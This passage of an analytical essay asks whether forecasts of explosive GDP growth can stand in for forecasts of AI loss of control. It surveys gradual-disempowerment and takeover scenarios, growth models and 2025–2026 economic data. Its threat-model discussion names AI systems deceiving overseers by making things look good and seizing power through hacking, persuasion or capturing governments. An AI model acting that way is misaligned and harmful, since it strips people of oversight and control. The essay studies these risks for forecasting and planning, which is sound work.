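Duvenaud's other example partly answers this. The English aristocracy owned the land and had political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Owning capital at the start did not preserve their position. But they lost it to other people, so the example supports Davidson's prediction about as well as Duvenaud's.

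Davidson argued that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI. He also doubted that AI would stay moderately misaligned for long, since millions of AI systems would be working on alignment and would probably either make progress or fail badly. If so, a slow decline would lead to either recovery or a faster takeover, both of which are easier to date. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the decline would damage the mechanisms by which societies correct their course, and Davidson's reassurance holds only while those mechanisms work.

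Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objected that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view people would organise and resist, and the course of events could branch, reverse or jump. The expectation of very advanced AI could itself cause a sudden social break, so slow technical change need not produce slow political change. A war or a general strike over AI would have a date, which weakens Barnett's argument. But reversals strengthen it, because human influence could fall below a given level, recover and fall again.

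### An illustrative curve

A simple curve shows how much the speed of the loss matters. Let *H*(*t*) be the share of today's human influence that remains at time *t*, and suppose

*H*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp((*t* − 2034) / *s*))

where *s*, in years, sets how slowly influence drains away. The curve is invented and forecasts nothing. A share *p* remains at the date

*t* = 2034 + *s* × ln((1 − *p*) / *p*)

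| *s* (years) | 90% remains | 50% remains | 10% remains | Years from 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2033.8 | 2034.0 | 2034.2 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 2030.7 | 2034.0 | 2037.3 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 2023.0 | 2034.0 | 2045.0 | 22.0 |

With *s* = 0.1, the threshold chosen for loss of control barely affects the date. With *s* = 1.5, forecasters who agree about the whole curve could still name dates more than six years apart because they choose different thresholds. With *s* = 5, humans had already lost a tenth of their influence by 2023. Kokotajlo allowed for something like this when he wrote that a gradual loss of control might have begun years earlier.

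Measurement error also makes it harder to name a date, especially the early date that people need if they want to act in time. With *s* = 1.5, influence falls by about 17 percentage points a year at the midpoint, but by only 6 points a year when 90% remains. An index that was off by 5 points would misdate the midpoint by less than four months and the 90% date by about ten months.

Six years of vagueness about the date of loss of control matters less when forecasts are far apart. Barnett's and Erdil's medians for 5% growth in the United States lie about 20 years apart, and forecasters who disagreed that much about loss of control would disagree on any reasonable threshold. But if the question is whether people will lose control within three years, as Christiano now asks, the choice of threshold could determine the answer.

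### Permanence, and whose control counts

The curve also doesn't show whether the loss of control is permanent, which is what defines a point of no return. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) represent human agency as a quantity between 0 and 1, with no universal threshold. They treat the probability that people avoid permanently losing their agency as a separate quantity. Low agency on a given date does not prove that the loss is permanent, and neither does a failure to recover by some later date.

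The point of no return on the curve could come while people still have 90% of their influence, if they already depend on AI too heavily to turn back. It might also never come, even if their influence falls to 20%, as long as they can still withdraw the powers they have delegated. The date depends on what would happen if people tried to regain control, which observers cannot tell from the current state of affairs. Even a failed attempt would not prove that the point had passed, because it might have succeeded with more effort.

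Climate scientists have dated a counterfactual of this kind. Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *The point of no return for climate action*, calculated the last year in which governments could begin to act and still meet a temperature target. To get a date, the researchers had to specify the target (less than 2°C of warming in 2100), the acceptable odds (a 67% chance of meeting it) and the policy that would follow, including how fast renewable energy would grow. The answer was 2035, or 2042 if technology removes large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air late in the century.

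A forecaster of AI risk would have to make similar choices, starting with what counts as an acceptable chance of keeping control and what policy people would adopt if they tried. The climate researchers also had a model that linked emissions to temperature. Nobody has a comparable model of how delegating decisions to AI affects people's ability to take them back.

The date also depends on whose control is being considered. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, control comes in degrees, and one group can lose it while another keeps it. A group can also lose control at a low level and keep it at a higher one. For example, the payments company Klarna gave much of its customer service to an AI system, the service got worse, and the company promised to rehire staff. Klarna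 had lost some control over its service but could still reverse the decision.

If Davidson is right about concentration, most people's influence would follow something like the falling curve while the influence of a few company owners and officials rose. Most people would have a date of disempowerment, though humanity as a whole might not. Kokotajlo wrote his definition for a particular group, people trying to reduce the risk from AI. They could lose their chance to do so while a president who had never thought about the subject could still order a halt.

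### Events that may never happen

A median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A forecast has no median date if the cumulative probability never reaches 50%. For example, a forecaster might give AI takeover a 10% chance by 2030, a 20% chance by 2035 and a 30% chance of ever happening.

The forecaster could give a median date conditional on a takeover happening. In this example it falls around 2032 or 2033, when the cumulative probability reaches 15%, half of the total 30%. But a headline that put the takeover in 2032 would mislead most readers, who would think a takeover more likely than not by then. Another forecaster who thought takeover 90% likely might give the same conditional median. The cumulative probabilities show the difference between the two forecasts, so anyone who quotes a date should quote them too.

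Growth timelines face the same problem, since explosive growth may never happen. Barnett could give an unconditional median of 2047 only because he thought his event more likely than not to happen eventually. Someone who gives 30% growth a 40% chance of ever occurring has no median date for it. Part of the gap between two people's growth timelines may therefore reflect different estimates of the chance that explosive growth never happens.

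### What a growth date buys

Using GDP solves the problem of naming a date that Barnett raised, but the looser half of his definition also counts an event of comparable significance. A slow takeover of human institutions could qualify, and someone would again have to say when it happened.

The larger difficulty is that the curve places almost no limit on when growth takes off. With *s* = 1.5, world output could first grow by 30% in 2029, when people still have 97% of their influence, in 2034, when they have half, or in 2045, when they have almost none. Both slow scenarios include rising prosperity. Kulveit and colleagues warn that GDP growth could hide the shift in economic power, and that almost all activity might eventually serve the purposes of AI systems. Growth could also surge while people kept full control, so a growth forecast gives a clear date, but not for the loss of control.

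Still, growth is probably a better proxy for gradual loss of control than for a sudden takeover. In the economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, people lose influence because firms widely replace workers with AI, which would normally also raise output. Slow adoption would delay both the loss of influence and the growth. A growth timeline might therefore fall in roughly the right decade, which would be less likely if a few expensive systems seized power before most firms had changed anything. The proxy is weaker for the cultural and political routes, since a government could automate its police in an economy growing by 3% a year.

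### Repairs for a risk forecast

Forecasters who want to date a gradual loss of control can agree on thresholds in advance, as political scientists already do for democracies that decline slowly. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) scores countries from 0 to 1 on its Electoral Democracy Index, and its *Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT) dataset* (2020) uses fixed rules to decide when a country's decline begins. Under the default settings of *get_eps*, the software function that finds the episodes, a fall of 0.01 in one year opens a possible episode, which counts only if the total fall reaches 0.1. Users can change these thresholds, although the project advises most of them not to.

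On yearly readings of the illustrative curve with *s* = 1.5, these rules would open an episode in 2029 and confirm it in 2031, when 88% of human influence remained, which would be early enough to be useful. The thresholds are conventions, but people who define decline differently could use them to agree on when it started. V-Dem's software also has rules for reversals, which would handle the uneven paths that Jedlička expects.

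Forecasters have no index of human influence to predict. A panel of experts could create one by rating human influence every year, and forecasters could predict the ratings. In Christiano's scenario, though, the experts would get much of their information from AI systems that had learned to make things look good.

Forecasters who expect a gradual loss of control can also give probabilities for periods. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put an additional 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding control of the Earth to AI in a way that ends in extinction. He placed four-fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050. A decade can contain most of a six-year transition, but separate probabilities for 2033 and 2034 would mean little without a precise threshold.

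Another option is to forecast several partial indicators and report the range of resulting dates. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of GDP that goes to AI, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, how much popular content people still create, and how complex legislation has become. Each of these is easier to measure than human control. None of them distinguishes harmful from useful delegation, which Kulveit and colleagues list as an open problem. Davidson thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could increase people's effective control, in which case most of these indicators would rise without anything going wrong.

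For military systems, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that methods like time-series forecasting might detect disempowerment before its worst effects. It warns that people might not notice small losses of control until they had already ceded authority. Forecasters could also use particular AI abilities as milestones. These are easier to observe but further from the loss of control itself.

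Planning may not require a specific event. Someone who debated the point with Kokotajlo compared early action to the time value of money, with each year of delay making action worth a little less. Kokotajlo replied that by the point of no return he meant a period in which the value of acting drops steeply. On either view, a planner can use a curve that shows how the value of acting falls over time. If the illustrative curve with *s* = 1.5 measured the value of safety work, a project that produced results in 2031 would keep 88% of its value, one that produced them in 2034 would keep half, and one that produced them in 2037 would keep 12%. A planner could use these figures to choose between a short project and a long one without deciding when people lost control, though the figures would not be enough to settle a bet.

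## What growth models say about the link from AI capability to GDP

A growth forecast can substitute for a risk forecast only if growth follows fairly closely from what AI systems can do. Economists' models of that link give widely different results. In some, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth, while in others output can double every year. Most of the disagreement is about the work that AI can't yet do and how much that work holds back the rest of the economy.

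### How automation could make growth explode

In standard growth theory, firms produce output with labour and with capital, such as machines and software. People can build machines faster than they can add workers, so each extra machine adds less output than the one before. These diminishing returns are why a country can't keep its growth high just by investing more.

AI that did people's work would weaken diminishing returns, because firms could build workers as well as machines. In the extreme case where capital does everything, output grows at the rate

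growth = *i* / *v* − *w*

where *i* is the share of output that people invest, *v* is the capital it takes to produce a dollar of output a year, and *w* is the share of capital that wears out each year. With *i* at 25%, *v* at $3.50 and *w* at 5%, which are not far from American figures, growth is about 2% a year. So full automation would not cause an explosion if capital stayed as costly as it is now. To reach Barnett's 30%, *v* would have to fall to about 71 cents, a fifth of today's figure. This might happen if AI workers were cheap to build and run. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, write that it is easy to get a short-term explosion out of the growth model that undergraduates learn, using parameter values that look innocuous.

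Automated research could add to this. Ideas get harder to find as people discover more of them. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate implying that a permanent doubling of research input raises the stock of ideas by only about 27% in the long run. On the same estimate, discovery speeds up only if research input grows by more than 2.86% for every 1% growth in the stock of ideas. As long as production needs people, 1% more ideas means roughly 1% more output and a 1% larger research budget, so discovery slows down unless the population grows. If AI systems did both production and research, better ideas would raise output, and the extra output would pay for more AI researchers. Research input might then grow fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. Economists call the limiting case, in which output heads towards infinity in a finite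 time, a singularity.

### How bottlenecks could prevent it

A bottleneck is a task that stays slow or costly and so limits total output, however cheap the other tasks become. In the simplest case, producers need all tasks in fixed proportions, as a builder needs both walls and a roof. Suppose AI makes a share *s* of work time *A* times as productive and leaves the rest unchanged. Work that used to take one hour now takes *s*/*A* + 1 − *s* hours, so output per worker rises by the factor

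1 / (*s*/*A* + 1 − *s*)

If AI makes half of all work ten times as productive, output rises by a factor of 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82. Spread over ten years, that is about 6% a year, and over twenty years about 3%. Even an unlimited speed-up of that half would only double output, because the other half takes as long as before.

| Share of work time that AI speeds up | Output after a tenfold speed-up | Output after an unlimited speed-up |
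|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

By the same formula, for output to grow by Barnett's threshold of 30% in a single year, starting from no automation, AI would have to make about a quarter of all work ten times as productive within that year. Ten straight years of 30% growth would multiply output nearly fourteenfold, and AI would have to cover at least 93% of today's work.

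Fixed proportions are a pessimistic assumption, because people buy more of what gets cheaper. Economists measure how readily people switch with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when proportions are fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold speed-up of half the work multiplies output by 2.3, and an unlimited speed-up multiplies it by 4. With an elasticity of 1, the tenfold speed-up multiplies output by 3.2, and output has no ceiling as the speed-up grows. Korinek and colleagues report estimates from below 1 to above 1, so it is unclear whether a ceiling exists.

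The growth of computing power since the 1970s is some evidence for bottlenecks. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones as saying that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. US growth stayed near 2% throughout. Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest weak links, like the failed rubber seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Software makes up about 2% of US output, so under fixed proportions an unlimited supply of it would make Americans only about 2% richer.

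The economist William Baumol noticed that industries whose productivity rises slowly take a growing share of spending because their products become relatively expensive. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) built this effect into a model of automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They found conditions under which growth stays steady even when machines do nearly everything, and showed that the same effect can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research.

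### Fitting a model to past automation

To gauge how much weak links have mattered, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, divided past US growth into the parts that came from better machines, better workers and automation. They found that the productivity of capital at individual tasks had risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. Automating a task therefore moves it from workers, whose productivity grows slowly, to machines, whose productivity grows quickly. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a seminar by Jones and Tonetti, puts automation's share of past growth at about half. The estimates are still being revised. In February, Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) quoted an earlier abstract that gave a gap of at least 5 points, on a slightly different comparison.

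Jones and Tonetti then simulated the future, and their model eventually produces a growth explosion. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes the results as output 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion that people might detect some time after 2100. He attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to the weight that economists give to weak links.

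The result depends on how fast automation spreads. In the fastest case in the same paper, everything improves as quickly as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Historical data can't settle the disagreement, since past machines automated tasks one at a time and left people to do the rest.

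Other models produce explosive growth despite bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes one by Tom Davidson and colleagues, in which a singularity is still possible if automation advances fast enough. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, researchers ran their own model with cautious investors and workers who change jobs slowly, and concluded that explosive growth could happen in more scenarios than they had thought. They also warned that a modeller who keeps adding bottlenecks until growth looks normal may be forcing that result. Korinek worked on both Davidson's model and one for Anthropic that predicts much less explosive growth, so the differences in results come largely from the assumptions.

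### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

The more moderate model comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published in September 2026 by the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI company Anthropic. It covers the US economy up to the start of 2030. Output comes from many tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them, and either labour or capital can do each task. In the model, AI affects only cognitive jobs (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ about 62% of workers.

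Each scenario sets how much of the economy's work AI can affect, how often people use it for that work, and how much it raises productivity when they do. Multiplying these three numbers by labour's 60% share of income gives approximately the rise in total factor productivity, which is the output the economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Each scenario also sets the proportion of AI use that replaces a worker outright and the number of new human tasks that appear for each task automated. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

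| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work on which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity where people use it | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
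| GDP growth over the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The extreme scenario requires very fast adoption. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of the economy's work and that people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. In the scenario, that 1.4% grows to 30% in three and a half years, doubling every nine or ten months. Firms would also have to stop creating new work for people to replace the work AI had taken over.

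Capital matters at least as much as adoption. Total factor productivity ends up only 13.4% above its path without AI, and more than half of the GDP gain comes from a 56% larger capital stock. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital grows more than five years of saving at historical rates would allow. They argue that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which investors finance worldwide and firms build in a year or two. If financing or electricity arrived more slowly, growth would fall short of 15%.

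Faster research adds almost nothing to GDP in the model. The stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI, because research still depends on physical tasks and because new ideas in this model do not speed up automation. The economists say the true effect is probably larger. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes the extreme scenario as one likely driven by AI systems that recursively improve themselves, but the model includes this self-improvement only as a higher assumed gain on each task.

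Growth of 15.4% would be the fastest in the United States since the Second World War, but it falls short of the growth definitions of transformative AI. Output would double in about four and a half years, rather than the four that Cotra and Christiano use, and growth would be about half of Barnett's 30%. The scenario also leaves out catastrophic risk and rapid progress in robotics, which could push growth higher. AI that did nearly half of today's cognitive work and was improving itself would worry many researchers, but we cannot tell from the model whether people would still control it.

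### The five assumptions behind double-digit growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI capabilities are exploding and expect this to continue, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Moll has bet money on a related claim, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms.

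One way to check a growth forecast is to work out the levels of income it implies. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, far faster than rich countries grow now. At 16.6% a year, an economy becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. Anyone who finds those levels absurd has reason to hesitate before predicting such rates. But this check only tests a forecast against intuition, and people in 1700 would have found today's incomes absurd too.

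Their main argument is that double-digit growth needs five assumptions to hold together.

To sustain rapid growth, automation must be fast and cover the whole economy. Suppose AI did all cognitive work at unlimited speed but no physical work. If the two were needed in fixed proportions, output would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.624), or about 2.7. Spread over ten years, that gain is about 10% growth a year, and growth would then stop until robots took over the physical work. Higher elasticities of substitution would raise this limit, but Moll and Imas are right that automating many tasks matters more than excelling at a few.

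Consumers must also keep spending heavily on what AI automates. Moll and Imas list what could draw spending elsewhere, including messy jobs, goods whose value lies in a relationship with another person, and scarce physical inputs. If software and legal advice became nearly free, a family might spend the savings on a nicer house in a good location. AI can't make more good locations, so spending would move towards things whose supply grows slowly.

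Someone must buy the extra output, and firms must invest to produce it. In the extreme scenario, demand could fall short because total labour income in 2030 is almost the same as it would have been without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher. Nearly all the new demand would have to come from the owners of capital, or from people who received transfers from them. Korinek and colleagues left out the possibility that lost wages would depress spending, so their 15% figure depends on the assumption that there will be enough demand for the extra output.

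Cyber incidents caused by AI must not destroy much economic value. AI that automates research must also make technology itself advance explosively. Korinek and colleagues could not get their model to show such an advance happening by 2030.

The last requirement looks too strict. The extreme scenario reaches 15% growth with almost no contribution from research and without automating physical work. Spreading capable AI through offices and building the computers to run it could alone produce a few years of double-digit growth. Sustaining that growth for a decade is harder because the economy would run out of cognitive work to automate, and at that point Moll and Imas's case is much stronger.

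They argue that explosive growth needs many things to go right together, whereas Kokotajlo argues that any one of several routes might be enough to cause a loss of control. So someone could accept both arguments and expect dangerous AI in an economy growing by 4% a year.

### What GDP statistics miss

Even if AI transformed production, GDP might not show it clearly. To measure real growth, statisticians have to separate changes in quantities from changes in prices, and the result depends on which prices they use.

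Suppose an economy spends $50 on computing and $50 on haircuts. The quantity of computing then rises a thousandfold while its price falls to a thousandth, and haircuts stay the same. At the old prices, output has grown about 500-fold. At the new prices, it has only doubled, because each unit of computing is valued at a thousandth of what it was. US statisticians take a geometric average of the two figures, which gives growth of about 32-fold.

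The researcher John Wentworth used this kind of effect to argue that we can learn almost nothing from smooth GDP curves about how smooth AI progress will be. He wrote that whatever AI fails to make cheaper will dominate later GDP figures, so GDP could look smooth even after a huge jump in AI. This claim is too strong for official US statistics, as the 32-fold figure shows. His argument works better if the share of spending on computing collapses, since the statistics then give the cheap goods very little weight. Wentworth preferred to value output at old prices when asking how strange the future would look to people today. A critic replied that old prices can mislead too. If someone found a way to make caviar cheaply and built a car that ran on it, output at today's prices would soar, but life would hardly change.

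New goods cause another problem because they have no price in the year before they appear. Suppose a household with $100 starts spending $10 on a new medicine that it would have bought for $1,000. Measured output is still $100. It excludes the gain from the medicine's arrival and reflects only later changes in the medicine's price and quantity.

The economist Philip Trammell has argued that full automation could raise or lower measured growth. AI would increase the output of existing goods, but it would also invent new goods that drew spending away from them. For example, the output of old goods might grow by 30% a year after full automation, while spending shifts to new goods whose quantities grow by only 1% a year once they are in the index. If old goods keep a tenth of spending, measured growth is 3.9%. If they keep a twentieth, it is under 2.5%, which is below the world economy's current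 growth rate. These numbers are invented, and the output of new goods might just as easily grow rapidly. But if it grew slowly, a forecaster could correctly predict full automation and still be wrong to predict 30% growth.

Economic statistics can also leave out investment. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) describes research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues on a productivity J-curve. When a major technology arrives, firms spend heavily on reorganising and retraining, but the statistics leave out much of what this spending creates, so measured productivity looks weak at first and improves only later.

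### Which obstacles to growth also reduce the risk

Anything that weakens or delays the link between AI capability and measured growth can lengthen a growth timeline. A forecaster should lengthen a risk timeline only if the same obstacle also makes a catastrophe less likely or delays it.

**Adoption lag.** In Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Korinek remarks that AI that can do amazing things will have no economic impact if nobody uses it. Its effect on risk could still be large. Suppose people use the extreme scenario's AI, which can affect half of all work and more than doubles productivity there, on only 13.5% of that work. To a first approximation, productivity then rises by 3%, the same as in the substantial scenario, where the AI is much weaker and far less able to cause harm.

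A commenter on *Updating my AI timelines* recalled the economist Robert Solow's famous 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US growth passed 4% in the following decade, so anyone judging computers by GDP in 1987 would have underrated them. Slow adoption reduces some dangers, because AI can't gradually take over decisions at firms that don't use it, and developers with fewer customers have less money for training. But it would not stop a capable system from attacking computer networks.

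Commenters on Barnett's post pointed out that rules against replacing workers with AI would slow economic growth without much delaying dangerous systems, while limits on chips would delay both. Barnett said he mainly imagined governments regulating AI by taxing or limiting graphics processors. He saw a better than 10% chance of controls that would leave the largest developers with less than 1% of the effective compute they would otherwise have. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

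The delay from a limit depends heavily on its size. Another commenter thought effective compute was doubling more than once a year, so a worldwide 100% tax on AI chips would delay progress by only months. Doubling the price halves the compute a budget can buy, which sets developers back one doubling. A 99% cut in compute sets them back between six and seven doublings, or more than six years if effective compute doubles annually. A third participant warned that a tax in only some countries would help chip designers who sold elsewhere.

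Rules against deploying AI could lower the risk of a gradual loss of control while doing little about a sudden one. By keeping people in their jobs, they keep firms and governments dependent on people, and Kulveit and colleagues think that dependence protects human influence.

**Bottlenecks in care and construction.** A shortage of carers would limit GDP without limiting a hostile AI in any obvious way. A shortage of builders could limit both, since data centres and power stations have to be built, but slow progress in housing or hospitals would not protect anyone from such an AI.

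Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damage to one link can be very harmful. He gives the example of a bad actor who uses AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Under the fixed-proportions formula, if a task takes 2% of work time, making it ten times as productive raises output by only 1.8%. An attacker who knew to disrupt that task, and made it a tenth as productive, would cut output by 90% at first and by 15% even after enough workers had moved over to help.

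If workers lose income and buy less, firms will produce less than AI would allow. Weak demand would affect the risk of losing control of AI mainly through funding. Developers might earn less and train smaller models, but a government that wanted AI for its army would probably keep paying for it. A slump could also lead voters to demand limits on AI, or lead desperate governments to drop them. Whether weak demand would raise or lower the risk is unclear, but the effect is probably small compared with the effect on GDP.

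**Price indexes.** How statisticians treat new goods does not directly affect what AI systems can do. The only connection is that people who watch GDP for warnings might act too late because the figures looked normal.

Unlike the other obstacles on Moll and Imas's list, a major AI-driven cyberattack, such as one that destroyed a large part of the banking system, would lower growth while providing strong evidence of danger. A forecaster who expects more such attacks should move a growth timeline later and a risk timeline earlier.

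### The constraints that growth and takeover share

A defender of growth forecasts can answer that this list leaves out the constraints that matter most. AI needs chips and electricity for any purpose. To hold territory or run a power grid without people, a hostile system would also need robots, and someone would have to have put AI in charge of important things. An economy short of all four would grow slowly and be hard to take over.

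*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) best supports this argument. Erdil doubts that AI could speed up its own development much inside one company, because research needs experiments and real-world data as well as thinking, and experiments need compute. He expects AI progress to accelerate only after AI has automated much of the economy and generated the money for far more chips. If he is right, growth would rise before or alongside superintelligence, and Kokotajlo's fastest route to a loss of control would be ruled out.

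He estimated that all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second. If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, that equals about four million brains, a tiny fraction of the world's workforce. He thought AI would at first be no better than a brain at turning computation into economic value, and that it would take around 20 years and perhaps $10 trillion a year of spending for AI's computing power to exceed that of all human brains.

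This is a good argument about when AI will do most of the world's work, but a weaker one about takeover, which may not need billions of workers. Four million tireless AI researchers or hackers would outnumber the staff of any AI company many times over, and the stock of chips has grown since 2024. The argument about research bottlenecks is more relevant to takeover, but Erdil called his own arguments there "not very strong". He gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled.

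Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Cotra's view that a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. It then examines the physical requirements for building a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that captures its energy. Physical requirements also matter for an AI takeover that depends on robot armies or new weapons, since these must be manufactured at scale as well as invented. They matter much less for a takeover through persuasion, hacking or the capture of an existing government, where the infrastructure already exists.

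Of the constraints that growth and loss of control share, growth forecasts best capture how far people put AI in charge. RAND's *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential* compares AI tools that assist people with autonomous agents. Annual growth is higher with agents by 3.8 percentage points on average and 2.6 at the median, and by 2045 the agent economy is more than three times as large. The comparison assumes that developers have solved AI safety, which is the point in dispute here. But if it is even roughly right, strong growth would be a sign that people had handed many decisions to AI, and weak growth would be some evidence that they had not.

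A forecaster who accepts this reply still doesn't need to forecast GDP, because chips, electricity, robots and the share of decisions that people delegate to AI are inputs to growth that can be forecast directly. A GDP forecast also depends on house-building, consumer spending and price indexes, which make it less certain but no more informative about danger.

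## Economic statistics and AI incidents in 2025 and 2026

Growth models differ in how closely GDP follows the abilities of AI systems. Data from 2025 and 2026 allow a first comparison of these models with events, because abilities rose quickly while statisticians measured the economy as usual.

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-open question about which problems are hard for computers to solve even approximately. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had been rising by about 14 points a year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November 2026, above that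 trend.

### Growth, productivity and jobs

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The bureau reports quarterly growth as if the pace lasted a whole year, so output rose about 1.1% over the three months. The figures for earlier quarters come from the bureau's *GDP Price Index* (2026), a list of its releases, and Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

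| Quarter | US growth at an annual rate |
|---|---|
| 2025, first | 0.1% |
| 2025, second | 4.0% |
| 2025, third | 4.4% (before a revision in September 2026) |
| 2025, fourth | 0.2% |
| 2026, first | 2.5% |
| 2026, second | 2.2% |
| 2026, third | 4.3% |

The latest figure for US quarterly GDP growth is the highest in three years (The Standard, *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher*, 2026). But GDP grew only 2.3% over the four quarters to September 2026, close to the rate of recent decades. The swings between quarters have ordinary causes, such as the fall in government spending and exports in late 2025.

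Growth estimates also change after publication. For the last quarter of 2025 the bureau published 1.4%, then 0.7%, then 0.5%, and Brown's chart of the revised series shows 0.2%. The estimate for the third quarter of 2026 rose from 3.4% to 4.3% in a month. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) attributes the upward revision in investment mainly to new software prices. When statisticians conclude that software was cheaper than they had thought, the same spending counts as more software, so real growth goes up. Revisions of this size are too small to matter for detecting 30% growth, but they could easily hide the first effects of AI.

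Output per hour is a better place to look for those effects than GDP, which also rises when more people work. It rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, at the low end of its range over the past two years. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives average growth of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, against 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. The difference has made output per hour almost 5% higher than it would have been at the earlier rate. But the faster period began three years before ChatGPT came out and includes the pandemic, so AI can explain only part of the gain.

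Workers received 53.0% of output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Kulveit and colleagues would expect such a fall if AI were displacing workers. *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025) reports that the economist William Nordhaus also treated a rising capital share as a sign of an approaching economic singularity. Nordhaus found little evidence of one in 2021. The labour share is weak evidence for either idea because it had already been drifting down since about 2000.

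U.S. employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and revisions took another 78,000 off the previous two months, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yet unemployment fell to 4%. Hiring and AI both improved over the year. Employers added an average of 86,000 jobs a month up to October, against 9,700 a month in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). Some economists think unemployment can now hold steady with almost no new jobs, because immigration has fallen and many older workers are retiring. The effect of AI would be hard to find in totals that depend so much on trade policy and demography.

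*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews research by Erik Brynjolfsson and others, who found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Researchers in Denmark found a similar decline but could not link it strongly to the firms that had adopted AI. Karger and colleagues conclude that AI may already be affecting some workers, but that its effect on the whole economy is still hard to separate from normal fluctuations.

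World growth, the measure in Barnett's definition, has slowed while AI has improved. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects growth to fall from 3.5% in 2025 to 3.1% in 2026, then rise to 3.4% in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026). War in the Middle East has kept oil above $100 a barrel, and AI investment has offset some of the economic damage.

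### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP by helping firms produce more with the same workers and machines. Building data centres also raises GDP, even if the AI they run never makes anyone more productive. Only the first kind of growth is evidence that AI's abilities are changing the economy.

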